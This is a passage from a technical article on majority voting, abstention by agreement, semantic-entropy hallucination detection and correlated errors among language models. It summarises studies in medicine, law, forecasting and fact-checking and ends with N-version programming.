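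Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama. This can happen even when voting lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and some wrong answer to each is more likely. On a third question, the right answer is the most likely, at 50 per cent. Taking the most common of a very large number of answers changes these chances to 0, 0 and 100 per cent. Accuracy falls on two of the three questions, but the average rises from 30 to 33 per cent.

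The average is the better measure for someone who wants as many right answers as possible. Counting the questions on which accuracy fell also makes the damage look worse than it is, because a fall from 2 per cent to zero counts as much as the largest fall, which was 47 points. Llama was barely better than guessing before voting, so its accuracy had little room to fall on many questions. The count is still a useful warning that voting makes a model repeat its most common wrong answers more consistently. A user who asks such a question twice without voting may get two different answers and notice that something is wrong, whereas voting gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

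When a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, taking more samples cannot fix the vote, even if the samples err independently. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated votes by drawing answers independently, using each model's estimated probability of giving each answer to a question. For five open models on two tests, the simulation reproduced almost all the agreement seen in votes that came out wrong. Condorcet's assumption of independence therefore seems to hold for repeated samples on a given question, but his other assumption, that each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, fails on some questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the simulation explained less of the agreement, as little as 59 per cent in one case, but those samples came from separate runs collected by others, and differences between the runs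 could account for the rest.

### Right answers that the vote overturns

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared voting with greedy decoding on even smaller models, which can run on a phone. They tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at full precision and compressed to 4-bit weights, on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500. Voting used five samples per problem. The table shows four of the eight combinations of model, precision and dataset, including the best and worst results for voting.

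| Model and test | Greedy answer right | Vote right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Compressed Gemma, MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Compressed Qwen, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

Across the eight combinations, the vote overturned a correct greedy answer on between 3 and 10.5 per cent of problems. In seven of them, it corrected more answers than it overturned. The exception was compressed Qwen on MATH-500, which lost 14 right answers and gained 8, a difference that could be due to chance. A small net gain can hide many wrong changes. Full-precision Qwen gained only 1.5 points on GSM8K because almost as many answers got worse as got better. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting both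 the answers corrected and the answers spoiled for methods that replace the majority's answer, since these can also spoil right answers.

The cause here seems to be the opposite of the one in Bahuguna's study. Both right and wrong answers were scattered. Qwen's five samples gave 3.8 different answers on average, and in 80 to 90 per cent of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes. Such thin margins leave much of the result to luck. Yang and colleagues expect more samples to reduce this kind of harm, though they tested only five.

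### Where voting pays

Voting works best when the answers are short and a program can check whether they match. For longer answers, a person or another model has to judge whether they agree. *PoTRE* (2026) used a second language model to pick the most common of up to 16 free-form answers to finance questions, which adds another source of error. Voting also helps less with agents that work in many steps, according to *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). On single questions, most errors come in the last step of reasoning and there are few possible answers, so different lines of reasoning often lead to the same correct answer.

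Voting also requires the right answer to be the model's most likely answer at the chosen temperature. If the model gives the right answer more than half the time, the spread of its wrong answers doesn't matter in a large vote. Otherwise, voting can succeed only when the errors are spread out enough that no single wrong answer is as common as the right one, which happens more easily in open-ended mathematics than on a test with four options.

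For a new question, a developer cannot see whether the right answer is the model's most likely one. It is a separate problem how well agreement between samples reveals this. But the developer can collect many answers to questions with known solutions, count how often each answer appears, and compare the accuracy of one sample with that of votes of different sizes. A small vote is often best. Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 votes to 17 raised accuracy by 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points on a large test of graduate-level knowledge.

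When a program can check answers, as with code that must pass tests, voting wastes information, because a checker can pick out a right answer that only one sample gave. Competition organisers found that gpt-oss-120b, given 20 attempts at each of 50 olympiad problems, produced at least one right answer to about 45.5 of them. Nitarach's votes among eight attempts got an average of 39.3 problems right and never more than 42. Some of that gap comes from the extra attempts, but on some problems the right answer was among the eight and lost the vote.

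## Using disagreement between answers to decide when not to answer

A majority vote returns an answer even when the win is narrow. But the developer can use the vote count to make the assistant abstain when too few samples agree. If ten replies to the woman's question split four, three and three, the assistant would then send her to a pharmacist instead of giving her the answer with four votes.

We can judge such a rule by its coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and its selective accuracy, which is the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each of 100 questions whose correct answers are known. The most common answer gets all ten votes on 50 questions and is right on 47 of them. It gets eight or nine votes on 20 questions (15 right), six or seven on 15 (8 right), and five or fewer on 15 (5 right).

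| Votes required | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum | 100% | 75.0% | 75 | 25 |
| 6 | 85% | 82.4% | 70 | 15 |
| 8 | 70% | 88.6% | 62 | 8 |
| 10 | 50% | 94.0% | 47 | 3 |

Every stricter rule also withholds right answers. Requiring ten votes instead of eight withholds five more wrong answers, but also 15 more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and who deals with the unanswered questions.

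### What a stricter vote filters out

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues developed a theory of these thresholds that separates two ways a question can be hard. A sample gives one of many scattered wrong answers with probability η, the question's "bewilderment". Otherwise, it gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability δ, the question's "deceptiveness", or else the right answer. The chance of a right answer is therefore (1 − η)(1 − δ). They proved that raising the threshold never adds right answers.

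Their formulas also show what unanimity is worth. If scattered errors never coincide, the probability that *n* unanimous samples are right is

$$\frac{(1-\delta)^n}{(1-\delta)^n+\delta^n}$$

With five samples, the probability that a unanimous answer is correct is 98.6 per cent for δ = 0.3, but only 0.1 per cent for δ = 0.8. Bewilderment drops out of the formula because it makes unanimity rarer without affecting which answer the samples agree on. At η = 0.5, five samples agree at most 3 per cent of the time. A strict threshold therefore filters out bewildering questions, but a deceptive question can pass it easily, and then the answer is almost certainly wrong.

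In their experiments, bewilderment seems to have been common enough for thresholds to help. When 50 copies of a Llama model did multiplication without showing their working, a strict threshold raised selective accuracy from 61 to 88 per cent. On expressions with several operations, selective accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent. The next table shows the results for the 500 heart-surgery notes from two Philadelphia hospitals.

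| Fact extracted from the note | One model | Vote with no abstention | Selective accuracy, strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of blood pumped out per beat | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Leakage of the mitral valve | 70% | 74% | 93% |

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the loss of coverage relatively modest, but for valve leakage the strict threshold left at least a fifth of the notes for a person to read. It gave right answers for at most 74 per cent of the notes, and these made up 93 per cent of the answers given, so coverage was at most 0.74/0.93, or about 80 per cent. That may still be worthwhile for a hospital that would otherwise have someone read every note.

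### Grouping answers by meaning

In free text, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature, dealt with this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They drew ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
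3. Estimate the probability of each group, and compute the entropy of these probabilities with the formula given earlier for ensembles. The result is the semantic entropy.

The simplest estimate of a group's probability is its share of the samples. If seven of ten replies tell the woman to ask a pharmacist, two tell her to go ahead and one suggests half a dose, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten tell her to ask a pharmacist, it is zero. Entropy computed over exact wording would be 3.32 bits in both cases if no two replies were worded identically.

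The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that may change when the model's answer is randomly sampled again. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers a detector flags against the share of right answers it flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting as half. This is the discrimination score described earlier. If two wrong answers have entropies of 0.3 and 0.9, and two right ones have 0.1 and 0.4, the wrong answer has the higher entropy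 in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate wrong answers as more certain than right ones.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.691, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.687. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and are now old. Grouping answers by meaning caused some false alarms, as when several replies gave the full date of a broadcaster's launch and another gave only the year.

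Later results have varied from model to model. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.892 on one 3-billion-parameter model and 0.691 on another, where a simpler detector based on word sequences scored 0.836. But these models answered only 5 and 12 of 200 questions correctly, so the ranking of the detectors could easily be due to chance.

### Errors that every sample repeats

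Farquhar and colleagues said that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this limitation in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the greedy answer all had the same wrong meaning, and tested detectors separately on these errors and on inconsistent ones. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answering science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, which is worse than guessing.

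Much of that result follows from the definition. When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is at or near zero, so a self-consistent error can hardly look more doubtful than a right answer. Detectors that don't rely on agreement also did worse, which is more informative. On the same questions, the score for asking the model whether its answer was true fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and the score for a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

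Tan and colleagues also compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, checking for agreement may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, especially since Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often.

Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors. On TruthfulQA, a test built around them, semantic entropy scored only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026).

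### High agreement on hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether high agreement usually means a right answer, using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, taken 50 at a time. The table applies an 80 per cent agreement threshold to the results on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test with four options per question.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Coverage at the threshold | Selective accuracy |
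| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in writing | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

With the full GPT-4.1, the threshold withheld nearly a quarter of the answers and raised accuracy by only four points. The model's answers agreed with each other more than the smaller models' answers did, but they were no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini's, so 48 per cent of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

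Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent, and its majority answer had the same content as before on only 35 per cent of them. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal disagreement that a fixed order hides.

The exact figures are uncertain. Fifty-three students on a graduate computing course collected the main data, and they may have shared code. They also wrote their own prompts, so runs of the same question differ in their prompts as well as in random sampling. Nobody recorded which versions of the models were used, and the answer key seems to be wrong for a few questions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's, agreeing 89 per cent of the time compared with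 82, but both models were right on 48 per cent of the questions. In a small check on newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36 per cent of its high-agreement answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20 per cent.

Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In a simulation, stopping once the answers reached a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing errors.

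### Checking one model against another

An error that one model repeats every time, called a self-consistent error, may not occur in another model. A much larger Llama model shared only 9.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined that probe's score with the score from the first model's own probe.

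On self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 70 billion parameters raised this to 0.879, but the larger model's probe reached 0.874 alone, so most of that gain came from having a better checker. The result with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model is better evidence that using a different model helps, because its probe scored 0.813 alone, less than Qwen's own, yet the combination reached 0.845. The method needs access to the models' internals and training answers labelled right or wrong.

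*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the models' outputs. It divides 40 samples among several models, pools the answers and computes semantic entropy over the pool. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has zero entropy when sampled alone, but the pooled entropy is above zero if the other models answer differently. The researchers drew teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

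Among 586 teams of strong models with similar abilities, the pooled AUROC was on average 1.8 per cent higher than the best member achieved with all 40 samples, and 5.6 per cent higher than the median member. The first gain is small, and would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.815. But 92 per cent of the teams beat their best member, and a developer often can't tell in advance which member will be best.

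Results depended on how the teams were chosen. When Till and colleagues required only that the models in a team have similar abilities, which allowed teams of weak models, 68 per cent of teams beat their best member. Weak models often disagree with right answers, which causes false alarms. Till and colleagues also warn that on a specialised topic, models that share a misconception can outvote the one that has the right answer.

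Ding's data show that models from different developers may share misconceptions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on the same 15 of 46 science questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice the rate expected from each model's habits. This is compatible with the 9.6 per cent that Tan and colleagues found, because they counted every question on which the first model repeated an error, including those the second model got right. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how similar the two developers' models are.

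### Thyroid scans from another source

Abstention suits medicine because a doctor can take over the uncertain cases. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to recognise cancer in ultrasound images of thyroid lumps. Their system referred an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much, or if their average predicted probability of cancer was neither high nor low. Otherwise it suggested either a needle biopsy or no biopsy.

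They tested the system on 5,000 images from the collection used to develop it, always holding the test images out of training. They then applied the same kind of ensemble to 614 images from another collection, without adjusting the thresholds.

| Measure | Original collection | New collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for detecting cancer | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
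| Images referred to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Benign images with a biopsy suggestion | 10.4% | 22.0% |

The warning partly worked, since the system referred twice as many of the unfamiliar images. But referral did not remove all the extra errors, and the share of benign images given an unnecessary biopsy suggestion also doubled. With a stricter threshold, which the team had originally chosen for the new collection, the system referred 83.7 per cent of the images to radiologists.

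Missed cancers are the more serious error. In the original collection, the system suggested no biopsy for 14 of 3,574 malignant images. In the new collection, it suggested no biopsy for only six images. None of them were malignant, but six images are far too few to show that the suggestion was safe.

In the original collection, confidence was a better signal of error than disagreement between the networks. Sadib and colleagues ranked the images by each signal and averaged the error rate over all levels of coverage. The average was 4.5 per cent when they ranked by disagreement, 3.1 per cent by the ensemble's confidence and 3.2 per cent by a single network's confidence. One network's confidence was nearly as good as that of all five, which fits the evidence from Abe and colleagues that an ensemble's disagreement adds little information beyond one network's confidence.

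### Dangerous answers with high agreement

An average error rate counts all mistakes equally, but in medicine some are much worse than others. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 language models. A radiologist had marked the options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. The team measured confidence by how strongly repeated samples agreed, with 1 meaning that all samples chose the same option. They called an answer dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, was clinically risky and had a confidence of at least 0.80.

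Repeated sampling barely improved safety. In eight of the models, a vote among up to 20 samples raised accuracy from 79.3 to 80.0 per cent and lowered the rate of high-risk errors from 9.4 to 9.1 per cent. Dangerous overconfidence, meaning a high-risk error with high agreement among the samples, occurred on 6.9 per cent of the questions. These cases made up about three-quarters of the high-risk errors, and a rule to abstain when agreement was below 0.80 would not have prevented them. Across all 34 models, average confidence was 94.9 per cent on right answers and 87.8 per cent on high-risk errors, a gap too small to separate them reliably.

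Using several models left much the same problem. Wind and colleagues tested four teams of three models and found that all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9 per cent of the questions. Even a rule requiring unanimity would have accepted those answers. The worst errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option.

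Giving the models relevant information helped far more than sampling them again. With a short explanation written by a clinician, the rate of high-risk errors across the 34 models fell from 12.0 to 2.6 per cent, and dangerous overconfidence fell from 8.0 to 1.6 per cent. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is a best case. When the software instead retrieved text from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, the two rates fell only to 9.6 and 5.7 per cent.

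## Combining models from different developers

Repeated samples from one model share its training data, its weights and most of its misconceptions. Models from different companies should have less in common. The developer of the medical assistant could send the ibuprofen question to models from three companies and take a vote. Voting helps only if the three models make different mistakes, and how often they agree is a poor test of that.

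### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they match in correctness on 82 per cent. Two models with 50 per cent accuracy and independent errors match on only 50 per cent. The accurate pair therefore looks much more alike when measured by raw agreement, even though errors are independent in both pairs.

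Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. Let *c*<sub>obs</sub> be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be their accuracies. Then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the two models with 90 per cent accuracy are both right or both wrong on 94 per cent of questions, their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.67. Each model is wrong alone on 3 per cent of questions, so both are wrong on 7 per cent. Each shares seven in ten of its errors with the other, compared with one in ten for independent models. A score of 0 means that the errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that the models always succeed and fail together.

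Error consistency treats two wrong answers as a match even when they are different answers, which do less harm in a vote. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that counts only identical answers as agreement. It also uses the models' probabilities, so that two models which give "yes" 51 and 49 per cent don't count as complete opposites. CAPA has the same form as error consistency, but for *N* multiple-choice questions it defines the two kinds of agreement as

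$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} p_1(i)\,p_2(i)$$

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{K_x-1}$$

Here *p*₁(*i*) and *p*₂(*i*) are the two models' probabilities for option *i* of question *x*, *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are their average probabilities for the right option, and *K<sub>x</sub>* is the number of options. The observed agreement is the chance that the models give the same answer if each answer is sampled from that model's probabilities.

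Suppose two models assign probability 1 to every answer they choose, and both are right on the same half of a set of four-option questions. Their error consistency is 1, whichever wrong options they choose on the other half. CAPA's chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or about 0.33. CAPA is 1 if the models choose the same wrong option every time, but falls to 0.25 if they always choose different ones, because their observed agreement is then 0.5.

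### Accurate models share more of their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards, which publish models' answers to standard tests.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
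| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair agreed more often than random choice would predict. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Comparing shared errors with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong options attract almost every model. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this in their study of 38 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to particular wrong answers. On average, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicted. The adjustment helps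 show whether two models are unusually alike, but it doesn't matter to a developer who takes a vote, because a shared error does the same damage whether it comes from the models or the question.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often. On HuggingFace, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8 and high accuracy about 5. Choosing models from different companies therefore reduces shared errors, but on Helm choosing accurate models increased them by much more.

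Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend held on two collections of questions and within the individual subjects they covered, and question difficulty explained little of it. The trend was stronger in models that developers had trained to follow instructions.

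Neither study establishes why this happens. Developers probably train on much of the same web text and then refine their models with similar methods. Some of the agreement could also come from mistakes in the answer keys, because when a key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The models in both studies are now old, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. But the trend weakens the case for voting, since the models a developer would most like to combine are the ones that share the most errors.

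### Judging and teaching other models

Shared errors also affect systems in which one model checks another. Developers often use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers. Researchers know that such judges favour their own answers, and many avoid the problem by using a judge from a different company.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because better models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's,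 although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 per cent.

Kim and colleagues showed how this can happen by using one model as the judge and treating its answers as the answer key for all the others. When the judge gets a question wrong, it marks the same mistake as correct in other models and marks the right answer as wrong. Every judge they tested therefore tended to overrate models weaker than itself and underrate stronger ones. The overrating was worst for models from the judge's own company or family.

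Developers can also use one model to label training examples for another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model already trained for a task labels examples for a larger model, which often becomes more accurate than the small one. Goel and colleagues trained 12 such pairs on 15 language tasks. The small models had an average accuracy of 79.2 per cent. Training on their labels raised the larger models' average from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent.

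The larger student model gained more when its mistakes differed from those of its smaller teacher. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and −0.35 after the team controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. One reason may be that a different teacher knows things the student doesn't. To check this, the team also trained each student on the correct labels and picked out the test questions that this version still got wrong but the teacher got right. The version trained on the teacher's labels answered 42.2 per cent of these correctly. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

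### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among models from different developers. Fifteen models from twelve companies answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access.

| Method | Questions right |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the fifteen models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all fifteen | 84.3% |
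| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right (oracle accuracy) | 98.4% |

The vote scored six points below the best model but almost ten points above the average model, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that majority voting doesn't help. A developer who has no test questions, and so can't tell which model is best, would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Developers who can test the models should use Gemini alone, or perhaps give the stronger models more weight in the vote.

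When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions would have been hard for any model. A few depended on a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling issued after the models were trained. For others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid. One question had a mistake in its options.

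With fifteen models and only four options, a high oracle accuracy is almost guaranteed. Fifteen models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7 per cent, of the questions. The oracle accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models collectively know nearly all the answers, although Manrique and colleagues interpret it that way. The gap between 84.3 and 98.4 per cent also doesn't show how much a better way of combining the answers could gain.

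Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the groups matched ability more than company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is only weak evidence for the trend that Kim and Goel found, because grouping models by raw agreement would produce such groups even if their errors were independent. Given their accuracies, Gemini and Claude Opus would choose the same option on about 79 per cent of questions by chance, and the two weakest models on about 40 per cent.

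### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Averaging many people's forecasts has a good record, so forecasting is a natural use for combining models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro computed each model's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of members, the three models were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones.

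Some of that correlation comes from surprising events rather than faults in the models. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a probability of 70 per cent and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7. Such surprises affect every forecaster, so averaging can't remove the error. Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but did not measure these on the same questions.

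Other results show that the models did share avoidable errors. All three overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove a bias they share. The combined forecast of the site's users had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, though the users could follow the news while the questions were open. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was almost the same, 0.78, when Spiro left out the questions where this seemed likely.

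Correlations are lower on tasks whose outcomes do not depend on chance. In *The ORCA Benchmark* by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), models from five companies did 500 everyday calculations, such as working out interest on savings, and got between 45 and 63 per cent right. Their errors were correlated at about 0.40 to 0.65. The researchers, most of whom work for the calculator company that supplied the reference answers, say that the models partly complement one another. By the same formula, five models with these correlations would be equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.9 independent ones.

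### A different family with the same errors

Two models from different families can have more in common than two sizes of the same model, though a developer might expect the opposite. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found one such case in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They gave four open models the same evidence on each of 300 factual claims. Each model had to call the claim supported or refuted, or say that the evidence was conflicting or insufficient. Alibaba's Qwen with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, Qwen with 27 billion on 156, Google's Gemma on 157 and NVIDIA's Nemotron on 99.

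| Pair | Error consistency | Same wrong verdict when both were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | 0.78 | 115 of 124 |
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 | 65 of 88 |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | 0.51 | 62 of 88 |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron 30B | 0.52 | 109 of 132 |
| Qwen 9B and Nemotron 30B | 0.28 | 57 of 94 |

The larger Qwen had more in common with Gemma than with the smaller Qwen, probably because it and Gemma were both strict about evidence. For example, one claim named two men who were sentenced to eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller Qwen accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while the larger Qwen and Gemma both labeled the evidence insufficient. Two models can therefore share errors because they apply the same standard of proof, even if their knowledge differs.

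Pavlíček and colleagues then tested whether a second opinion from another model family corrects more errors. Two copies of the larger Qwen picked out quotations for and against a claim, and an auditor decided what each quotation showed without seeing the copies' comments on it. Software then derived a verdict, which replaced the one the larger Qwen had given alone. If the auditor accepted too little evidence for a verdict, the original stood.

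This raised the number of right verdicts from 156 to 176 with the larger Qwen as auditor, 177 with Gemma and 186 with the small Qwen. The small Qwen's verdicts also had the least in common with the original ones, so the most helpful auditor was the model whose errors differed most, and it was from the same family. But the small Qwen was right on 186 claims by itself, so the procedure did no better than using that model alone.

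These results come from a single run, and the conditions may have favoured the small Qwen. The team wrote the instructions while working with that model, and ran all four models in compressed form with reasoning switched off. Nemotron had the least in common with the small Qwen, which shows that a model from another family can bring different errors, but it was by far the least accurate of the four.

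### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers relied on independent errors long before AI developers did. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and a majority vote decides the output. By the 1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs in important systems and treating disagreement as a warning. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On part of the Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

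The expected gain depended on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, independent failures would coincide on one input in a million. But suppose all the failures fall on the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, where each program fails one time in ten. Each program's overall failure rate is unchanged, yet both fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent failures. As with Condorcet's voters, this can happen even if the programmers never communicate, provided they find the same things difficult.

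Knight and Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

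Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed. In a questionnaire, the students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

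### Voting over programs written by AI

N-version programming remained rare, partly because paying several teams to write the same software is expensive. Language models have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them run and correct their own code. They produced 69 versions using combinations of 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of the 48 then made no mistakes on a million inputs.

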